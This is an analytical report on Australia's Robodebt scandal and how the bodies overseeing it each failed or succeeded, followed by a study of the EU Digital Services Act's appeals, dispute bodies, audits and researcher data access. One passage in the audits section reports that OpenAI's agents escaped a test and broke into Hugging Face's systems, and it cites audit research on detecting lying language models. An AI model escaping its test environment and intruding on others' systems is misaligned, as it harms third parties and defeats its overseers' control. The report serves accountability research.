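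The campaign could prove that averaging produced false debts, but not how often. Its 1,231 accounts came from people who chose to submit them, about 0.3% of the people with unlawful debts. The department said that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, which the department denied. Neither figure measured how often debts were wrong, because the 80% included false debts created by averaging.

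Campaigners could not show that officials had doubted the scheme's legality from the start. In 2017, Justin Warren, an advocate, asked for 12 documents, including early business plans, under freedom of information law. According to The New Daily's *Tribunal rules robodebt documents must be kept under wraps* (2022), a tribunal decided in December 2022 to release one of them.

People who complained publicly about a false debt also risked having the government give the media information about them. Tudge used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of his power.

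RealKM credits campaigns in which #NotMyDebt took part with getting tens of thousands of debts recalled from debt collectors and keeping the scheme from spreading to aged and disability pensioners, although income averaging continued. Many organisations were applying pressure at the time, so it is hard to say how much #NotMyDebt's volunteers contributed to these results.

### The Ombudsman's two reports

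The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies and can open an investigation without one. He can demand information but can only recommend changes. After complaints drew his attention to Robodebt, he began investigating it in January 2017 and asked, among other things, whether it complied with the law.

In its first reply to the Ombudsman, in February, the Department of Social Services left out the 2014 legal advice. It supplied only a new opinion, obtained during the investigation, that defended averaging as a last resort. The Ombudsman's office became suspicious when the other department sent it a 2015 document that mentioned a need for new legislation. The office asked again and on 1 March received both opinions, along with a false assurance that officials had changed the process to deal with the earlier concerns. Nine years later, the *Operation Myrtleford Investigation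 Report* (2026) of the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) concluded that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or attempted to do so in both replies.

The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 identified several flaws but did not call averaging unlawful. Officials' dishonesty only partly explains this omission, because the Ombudsman's office had the 2014 advice by then. His staff had also drafted a passage about legality, which the Royal Commission thought the acting Ombudsman should have kept. Instead he relied heavily on a written assurance from the head of Social Services, who had not checked whether it was true. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports that the Commission concluded the investigation "did more harm than good" because ministers and officials could cite it against their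 critics.

The Australian Government's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes that most of the people affected were targeted after early 2017. The version of the scheme that began in February 2017 accounted for 681,292 reviews.

A later Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, drafted a section on the scheme's legality for a follow-up report in February 2019. Renée Leon, by then head of Human Services, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain" and asked him to remove the section, which he did. Two weeks after he agreed, government lawyers advised Leon that a woman suing over an averaged debt had good prospects of winning, but Leon did not correct what she had told Manthorpe.

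### Tribunal rulings that nobody could read

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review and cancel a recipient's debt, reached the right answer much sooner. From 2016 its members set aside a number of decisions based on averaging. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who had served on the tribunal for decades, ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible when the Royal Commission reported, counts this as the first of five such rulings by Carney (*Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*).

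The tribunal did not publish rulings at this first level. If the department had appealed, the case would have moved to a second level, where rulings were public. According to the Goulburn Post, Carney told the Royal Commission that the department normally appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake, but it never appealed a ruling that a Robodebt was unenforceable. The department could therefore lose a case, cancel one debt and keep using averaging for everybody else. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Commission's finding that this shielded the government from bad publicity.

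This secrecy kept the volunteers and the tribunal from helping each other. The volunteers had hundreds of similar stories but no legal authority. The tribunal, which saw one file at a time, had established the law. If Carney's first ruling had been public, #NotMyDebt could have posted it within a day for any recipient to quote in an appeal.

The barrister Peter Hanks made the argument publicly at a conference in July 2017, and Carney made it in an article published in April 2018. The article worried some officials at Social Services, who asked an outside law firm for advice. The firm sent an unfavourable draft that August. The department paid for the advice but did not have it finalised or pass it to the minister.

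### The Senate's limited reach

A Senate committee heard from recipients and advocates, and recommended in June 2017 that the government suspend the online system until its unfairness was fixed, but the government kept it running. A second Senate inquiry, which began in July 2019, asked for the legal advice behind the scheme, and ministers refused to hand it over. Senators can embarrass a government and give witnesses a public platform, but in practice they have few ways to force ministers to produce documents or change a policy.

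### How the court cases ended averaging

Madeleine Masterton, a client of Victoria Legal Aid, sued in the Federal Court on 4 February 2019, and five days later the department recalculated her debt. The Royal Commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging. A second client, Deanna Amato, sued in June.

The department could not lose this case quietly, because a judgment would be public and would apply to the averaging method as well as to the individual debt. Government lawyers therefore had to assess the risk properly, and they recommended consulting the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. The Solicitor-General's opinion, dated 24 September, was that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Leon did not tell her minister about this opinion for five weeks. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely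 by averaging, and on 27 November the court declared, with the government's consent, that the demand on Amato was invalid.

The campaign's evidence reached the court only indirectly, because a judge who reviews one decision needs that person's records, and other people's accounts add little, even in large numbers. Victoria Legal Aid describes its case as a contribution to a broader campaign. That seems fair, although nobody can tell whether the organisation would have sued when it did without the publicity.

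A class action began on the day of the government's announcement. In 2020 the government settled it and cancelled every debt that relied on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. SBS News' *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* puts the money wrongly taken at A$721 million.

### What the Royal Commission could demand

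Unlike the volunteers, the Royal Commission that a new government set up in August 2022 had the legal power to demand documents. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Commission issued 180 notices to produce documents, received more than 958,000 documents in response, and heard from 115 witnesses. It obtained the 2014 advice, the comparison of averaged and manual debts, and the emails about what to tell the Ombudsman.

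The Royal Commission also heard from recipients and from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts. Their evidence carried more weight here because the Commission could compare it with the government's own files, which showed that particular officials had reason to expect the harm recipients described. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many of the findings recognise the work of advocates.

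The report came out on 7 July 2023, more than three and a half years after averaging ended. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would have helped both the campaign and the Ombudsman:

- publish tribunal rulings on social security that involve significant points of law;
- give officials a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations;
- publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them;
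- consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems;
- consult the main advocacy groups before changing the benefit system.

The government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle. It did not count the Commission's closing proposal to repeal the exemption for Cabinet documents in freedom of information law.

### Compensation and corruption findings

The Commission also referred six people to the NACC, which decided in 2024 not to investigate them. It later reversed that decision and began its investigation in April 2025. On 11 March 2026 it announced that two of the six, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had misled Social Services officials during the preparation of the Cabinet proposal. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the four people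 cleared included Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the NACC will not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, partly because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made to the investigators.

The Commission's evidence had more effect on compensation. The first class action settled for A$112 million before any of that evidence was available. Lawyers reopened the case, and the government agreed to a further settlement in September 2025, which a judge approved on 23 June 2026 (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). The settlement is worth A$548.5 million, of which about 125,000 people will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme has now cost the government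 more than A$2.4 billion.

Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that funded the class action has since appealed over its own payout. In September, Parliament passed a law to exempt the compensation from tax and from income tests, which might otherwise have reduced recipients' benefits (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

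### Speed of detection and power to compel

| | When it acted publicly or ruled | Time since July 2015 | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **#NotMyDebt** | December 2016 | 18 months | Nothing |
| **Tribunal (Carney's first ruling)** | March 2017 | 20 months | Cancellation of one debt |
| **Ombudsman** | April 2017 | 21 months | Information, but no change |
| **Senate committee** | June 2017 | Almost 2 years | Little in practice |
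| **Federal Court** | November 2019 | 4 years and 4 months | An end to unlawful demands |
| **Royal Commission** | July 2023 | 8 years | Evidence, but no change |

Robodebt does not show that a crowd detects faults faster than officials do, although the volunteers were quick. Some tribunal members set aside averaged debts in 2016, perhaps before #NotMyDebt existed, and the department's analysis dated from 2014. The volunteers' advantage was that they told the public what they found. Averaging still continued for almost three years after the site's launch, and the decisive step came from lawyers who could make the government answer in court.

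The power to obtain information was not enough by itself either. The Ombudsman had that power and eventually received the crucial document, but he accepted the department's explanation of it. Masterton and Amato had no reason to accept such an explanation, because the department was asking them for the money.

How far this applies to other systems depends on how visible the fault is. A Robodebt recipient could find the error with a payslip and a calculator. Amsterdam's model flagged women more often than men, which a wrongly flagged applicant could not have discovered from their own file. A website collecting many such applicants' stories would not have established it either.

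## The EU's Digital Services Act: a regulator supported by users, auditors and researchers

Volunteers, a tribunal and an ombudsman each had part of the case against Robodebt but had few ways to combine what they knew. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, tries to connect the groups that oversee online platforms. Users receive reasons for moderation decisions and can appeal them, researchers and expert groups look for wider faults, auditors check whether platforms comply, and a public authority can impose fines. The Act covers software that removes posts and suspends accounts, and recommender systems, which choose what people see.

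The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. *Digital Services Act*, a legal summary (Peers, 2026), reports that ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox joined this group in August 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for this group. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators supervise smaller platforms and certify or vet many of the outsiders who take part in oversight.

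| Part of the Act | Who does the work | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement of reasons** | Platform | An explanation for the user and an entry in a public database |
| **Internal appeal** | User, then platform | A second decision |
| **Dispute settlement** | Independent certified body | A ruling that does not bind the platform |
| **Trusted flagging** | Expert organisation | Reports of illegal content that get priority |
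| **Yearly risk assessment** | Platform | An account of the harms its systems may cause and its measures against them |
| **Yearly audit** | Firm hired by the platform | An opinion on whether the platform complies |
| **Data access** | Researchers | Independent evidence |
| **Enforcement** | Commission | Binding commitments, orders and fines |

In principle, each part of the system produces information that the next part can use. Users need to know the reason for a platform's decision to appeal it, and many successful appeals point to a fault that the platform should include in its risk assessment. Auditors check that assessment, researchers can test it against the platform's data, and the Commission can use everything they find.

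### One photograph, from removal to restoration

In December 2025 a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes challenged Facebook's removal of a picture of a nude person. Both nipples were blurred, as the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta, require. The case appears in the *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified dispute bodies.

When a platform removes a post for breaking the law or the platform's own rules, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement has to identify the law or rule, disclose any use of software, and explain how to appeal. The platform also sends a version without personal data to a public database.

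The user then has at least six months to appeal to the platform free of charge. The Act requires qualified staff to supervise the decision, so the platform cannot leave it to software alone. Green's work on human overseers suggests that this supervision is a weak guarantee on its own. Users can also skip the appeal and go straight to a dispute body, as the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body* confirms.

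The Appeals Centre asks the platform for the disputed content and compares it with the platform's own policies, taking human rights into account. In this case it disagreed with Meta and recommended restoring the photograph for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026, about three months after the photographer complained. Meta could have refused, because the Act only requires platforms to engage with these bodies in good faith. The photographer would then have had to go to court.

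The ruling repaired one decision. It did not require Meta to find out whether its software had removed other photographs with the same blurring.

### Reasons that explain little

The public database should help with that second task, because outsiders can search it for patterns. Its form has 35 fields, but the Act requires only that reasons be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that no benchmark exists for this standard, so each platform decides how much detail to give. The form offers 17 broad categories, including three catch-alls, and the fields for more specific reasons are optional. Most submissions cite only a breach of the platform's terms. Nobody could tell from such an entry whether software had overlooked the blurring in a photograph or had misread the rule.

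*Record Sufficiency* (2026) graded 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms. All recorded whether the decision was automated, but only five stated that the platform did not consider the content illegal. That information matters for measuring how much lawful speech platforms remove under their own rules. With only one statement per platform, the study is better evidence of what the form lets platforms omit than of how often they omit it.

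Even the data in a compulsory field can be misleading. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes research that found Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but no fully automated decisions in the database. The company may have applied two definitions of "fully automated", but a researcher who relied on the database would have concluded that a person took part in every decision.

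### What the appeal figures measure

Users have used internal appeals heavily. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) counts 165 million appealed decisions, of which platforms reversed 30%, or almost 50 million. The rate was higher in the second half of 2025. Maynard calculates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that the largest platforms decided 45.3 million complaints in those six months and at least partly reversed their original decisions in 17.7 million cases, or 39.1%. The companies report these figures themselves, and TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the total.

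The reversal rate covers only decisions that users appealed, so a rate of about 40% does not mean that 40% of all decisions were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If users appeal 60 of the wrongful removals and 90 of the correct ones, and the platform decides every appeal correctly, it will reverse 60 of 150 decisions, or 40%. Yet only 10% of the removals were mistakes. The other 40 wrongly removed posts stay down because nobody appealed.

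The number of people who appeal depends on how easily they can find the form. The Commission raised concerns about this at Meta in October 2025. On 30 November 2026, it made Meta's promises to simplify its tools for reporting content and appealing binding (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to introduce the simpler tools.

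### Winning without a review

Dispute bodies handle far fewer cases than the platforms do. The Appeals Centre received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and could accept about half of them. Its decisions took 65 days on average.

| Appeals Centre decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed with the platform after seeing the content** | 1,193 | 12% |
| **Disagreed with the platform after seeing the content** | 1,714 | 17% |
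| **Decided for the user because the platform sent no content** | 7,378 | 72% |

The Appeals Centre disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases it could examine, but it examined fewer than three in ten. Most of the rest concerned suspended accounts. Users sent more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspensions, and platforms supplied the content needed to decide fewer than 150 of them. When a platform doesn't supply that content, the user wins by default, but the account often stays suspended.

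User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has had similar trouble. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo et al., 2026) reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of completed cases. But in cases where the platform should have supplied restricted content for review, User Rights decided 66% on the grounds that information was missing. The 84.4% is therefore a poor measure of how often platforms misjudge posts.

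The same article reports that content ended up as User Rights had recommended in almost 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of Meta cases. The people who complained got what they wanted from TikTok 69% of the time and from Meta less than 7%. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and the other three work for a company that sells moderation software, so all five have an interest in the system's growth. Their figures still show how much the effect of a non-binding ruling depends on the company that receives it.

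Platforms also have complaints, mostly about money. Eleven bodies now hear disputes free to users, and the platform pays regardless of who wins. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) argues that this rewards quantity. It draws on the experience of an industry partnership that runs a working group of platforms. The idea for these bodies came partly from a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which outside review made a platform's decisions more accurate. In that experiment, however, users paid a fee and got it back only if they won, and the rulings were binding. The Act allows a small fee, but competition between bodies for users has driven it to zero.

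A fee would discourage weak claims. Complaining is now free, but with a €10 fee refunded only to winners, someone with a one-in-ten chance of winning would expect to lose €9. The fee would also put off some people with strong claims over a single post. User Rights rejected 4,281 of its 8,749 complaints as inadmissible, which supports the platforms' case for filtering. But about half of those rejections were for complaints that fell outside the limits of the Act. Many users evidently do not understand those limits, and charging them a fee would not change that.

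CCIA, a technology industry association, warned in its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that users can choose their body and may pick whichever is most likely to side with them. It wanted safeguards for consistency, and admissibility checks before a case reaches the platform. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study published in November 2026, lists five problem areas: fees, eligibility, the exchange of case information, telling users that the bodies exist, and carrying out rulings.

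### Groups that collect cases

Trusted flaggers are organisations with expertise in a particular kind of illegal content, such as child abuse images or fraud. A Digital Services Coordinator grants the status, and platforms must then deal with the organisation's reports first. The platform still decides whether to remove anything. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, doubted that flaggers could make much difference at the scale of a large platform unless they automated their own work. The status gives flaggers no right to examine the algorithms that spread what they report.

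Organisations can use a set of disputes to find problems that a single report would not reveal. digiQ, a Slovak association, sent the Appeals Centre posts in Slovak that attacked Roma, migrants, Muslims and others. The Appeals Centre found that 84% of those it could review broke the platforms' hate speech rules. Many had escaped automated filters, and the platforms had not assessed others at all. Dozens of such posts suggest that moderation works badly in Slovak, whereas one could be an oversight. Italian Wikipedia's patrollers similarly traced scattered errors to one small word.

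In March 2026 the Commission and the board of national regulators asked the Appeals Centre for evidence on systemic risks, and it sent them cases from digiQ and two other groups. This is the clearest example of one part of the Act supplying evidence to another. The Appeals Centre had also sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' complaints, but it knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

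### Following a fault in a recommender system

An appeal is little use against a recommendation, because the platform has not taken anything away from the person who sees it. Suppose a group of researchers suspects that a video platform shows more and more extreme dieting videos to teenagers who linger on one. The case would take a different route:

1. **Choice.** A teenager can switch to a feed that does not use profiling, which the largest platforms must offer.
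2. **Risk assessment.** The platform must examine whether its recommender harms minors' wellbeing, and reduce the risk.
3. **Audit.** An outside firm checks whether the platform has done this properly.
4. **Public data.** The researchers count the dieting videos on the platform and see how popular they are.
5. **Restricted data.** They ask a regulator for records of which videos the platform recommended to which age groups.
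6. **Enforcement.** The Commission compares their findings with the platform's assessment, demands further information, and can open a case.

A feed that doesn't use profiling helps only the users who choose it. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) states that platforms should present feeds with and without profiling equally, without nudging users towards profiling, and should stop collecting data for profiling while the feed without it is on. It adds that a recommendation with serious consequences may count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

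The remaining steps depend on the platform's honesty about its own system, or on somebody else being able to check.

### Four assessments that missed a problem

Every year, platforms must look for several kinds of systemic risk, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* reports that the first official survey of these risks described serious dangers but rated the platforms' countermeasures as effective.

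A recent case gives reason for doubt. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had produced billions of views in the EU. Many of the advertisements used fake endorsements from public figures. In the Commission's provisional view, Meta had identified the risk but never analysed it adequately, and the risk had remained largely unchanged through its first four yearly assessments. Users were best placed to spot the scams but lacked adequate tools for reporting them.

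Meta can still contest these findings. The Act requires a yearly audit of these same duties, so if the findings hold, either the auditors missed the weakness or their reports did not lead Meta to fix it.

### Auditors whom the platforms pay

A platform chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will act on the recommendations or justify not following them. It must eventually publish the audit, but may remove confidential material.

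The Act provides some protection against lenient audits. The auditing firm's fee cannot depend on the result, and the firm cannot sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit. It also cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years. These are stricter than New York's rules for audits of hiring tools, but auditors still have the same incentive to please a client that may hire them again.

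Terzis and colleagues were more worried about a slower kind of capture. Large accounting firms already have the staff and the clients, and they are used to checking a company's procedures against a standard list. If they dominate the market, they may audit a recommender by checking only whether the platform held the right meetings and kept the right documents. Researchers who know how to test an algorithm may become subcontractors with little time and no control over the conclusions. Terzis and colleagues wrote before the first results were available, so this was a forecast based on the law, the firms' consultation responses and the services they advertised.

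Ayres and Braithwaite would have given a public-interest group a direct role in the audit. The Act lets users' groups contribute evidence, but the auditor answers to the platform and the regulator. Paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random, as in the Indian experiment with environmental auditors, would more directly address their incentive to favour the platforms that pay them.

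### How much an auditor needs to see

Under the Act, platforms must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. Outside investigators often get much less access elsewhere. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. They could investigate only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses this case to explain why an auditor's resources matter.

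They varied three of them: how far the auditor could see inside a model, how many queries the auditor could send, and how large a program the auditor could use to analyse the answers. They then trained programs to perform three kinds of audit and measured the results.

| Task | Models tested | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| **Measuring unfairness between two groups** | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing |
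| **Detecting a developer who substitutes answers to a different input** | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's inner layers |
| **Detecting lies** | Four large language models | Access to one inner layer, with modest gains from queries and computing |

The first result makes sense because unfairness is a difference between averages, and a small sample can miss that difference. This may have happened in Twitter's first test of its cropping software. Seeing the code would not make up for having too small a sample.

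Collecting more answers does not prevent cheating, because a dishonest company can falsify ten thousand as easily as a hundred. Volkswagen's cars passed their official emissions tests in a similar way.

These findings suggest that a platform that wants to keep its source code secret could compromise by offering an auditor more queries, provided that the audit concerns fairness and somebody has ruled out manipulation. The evidence is preliminary because the tests used tiny classifiers trained on artificial data, and none involved a recommender with millions of real users.

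### Asking for the data

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to platform data. Since 2023, they have been able to ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and view counts. For anything else, a regulator must vet them and send the platform a formal request. The researchers in the dieting example would need this second route, which opened in late October 2025.

Researchers' access to platform data has started slowly. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on 28 October, the day the official portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The team applied through the Dutch regulator, but the Irish regulator had to decide because TikTok's European base is in Ireland. On 19 February 2026, the Irish regulator told the team it had failed five of the seven criteria. Three months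 later, officials were meeting platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

Researchers applying for data must justify precisely which data they need before they have seen any, and *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that they may lack the knowledge to do this. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data to help, but the law does not settle what the catalogues must contain or define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, found that platforms prefer to read the term narrowly, as numbers that they have already defined, grouped and made anonymous. Researchers who wanted to know the order in which a recommender offered dieting videos to teenagers might therefore learn only how many the teenagers watched.

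Funding problems make it even harder for researchers to get access to data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) observes that funders often want proof of access before they award a grant, but few academics can spend months applying for access without a grant.

The older route is uneven too. According to the media scholar Axel Bruns's blog, X rejects about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three-quarters. Even approved researchers may not get a full picture, as the literature reviewed in *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) indicates that the data from platforms' research tools differ from what ordinary users see. Volunteers could expose the difference by donating records of what appears on their own screens.

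Platforms object that giving researchers access to data endangers users' privacy and the platforms' own secrets. The privacy concern is serious, since a record of what a teenager watched can reveal an illness. The regulator therefore vets researchers, checks their plans for storing data, and can set conditions on access. A platform can suggest conditions but cannot impose them. It can also ask the regulator to change a request if the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must then propose another way to study the question. In the Ad Observatory's case, Facebook judged its own privacy objection. Under the Act, a regulator judges such objections, which is an improvement even if the regulator is slow.

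### The decision against X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Act. It found that the blue checkmarks on paid accounts deceived users, that X's advertisement archive was inadequate, and that the company had obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

The third finding sets useful limits for other platforms. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* explains that a platform may not charge so much that it restricts research, or reject researchers just because they have no university post or live outside the EU. The research itself must concern risks within the EU.

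X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. According to Cook and Chan (2026) in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, the US Justice Department applied to support the company in September 2026, and the Commission replied that it had a solid case. X has also begun new cases against the Irish regulator, as The Irish Times' *X launches fresh court challenges against Coimisiún na Meán* (2026) reports. Courts have so far mostly backed the Commission's decisions about which companies face the strictest rules. Amazon and the retailer Zalando lost in the General Court and have appealed.

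Scott (2026) calculates in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that fines under the Act have reached €870 million. The Chinese shopping sites AliExpress and Temu owe 86% of that, including €550 million for AliExpress. These sums are well below what the Commission could demand from the largest firms, because the Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's yearly worldwide turnover, plus daily penalties if the company ignores a decision.

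Slow enforcement is a bigger weakness than the size of the fines. X's case took two years. The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and reached its provisional view on scam advertisements in December 2026. If the researchers in the dieting example waited four months for approval, spent a year on the analysis and then gave the Commission their results, a teenager of 14 could be an adult before the Commission ordered any change. The Commission can speed up a case by accepting binding commitments, as it did with Meta's appeal forms.

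In the meantime, users may not be able to enforce the Act themselves. Peers notes that EU case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking it, a right that Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme included.

### Fears for free expression

Some critics consider this arrangement a danger to free speech, because a platform facing a large fine for failing to reduce vaguely defined risks, such as harm to "civic discourse", may remove lawful posts to be safe. The US government has called the Act censorship. The Commission responds that users have overturned nearly 50 million platform decisions with the Act's help, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*.

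That is a good reply to the claim that the Act only removes speech. It doesn't settle whether the threat of fines also causes extra removals, because a platform could both delete more posts and restore more of them. Some successful complaints also lead to removals. In the cases it reviewed in full, the Appeals Centre told platforms to take down about 1,350 posts they had left up and to restore about 300 they had removed. Campaigners against hate speech had submitted many of the cases that led to takedowns. The Appeals Centre was applying the platforms' own rules, so it was asking for stricter enforcement of existing limits on speech, not new limits.

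Several features of the Act reduce the danger. Platforms must assess risks to free expression, among other risks, and nobody may order them to monitor everything their users post. Only a court can ban a platform, and only if the platform has refused to remove illegal content. Lawmakers made dispute rulings non-binding, partly because critics feared a private system of justice. As a result, an unelected body cannot force platforms to publish or delete content, but Meta can disregard most of the rulings against it.

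The decision against X is weak evidence of censorship, since it concerned checkmarks, advertising records and research data and did not order X to remove any opinion. The scam advertisement case is closer to regulating content, but few people defend fraud as speech. A fine for recommending lawful political posts would be a harder case. Researchers would need a random sample of removed posts, with the text and the exact reason for each removal, to judge whether platforms were already silencing people for fear of such a fine. The public database does not include the posts, and most of its entries do not give a reason precise enough to check.
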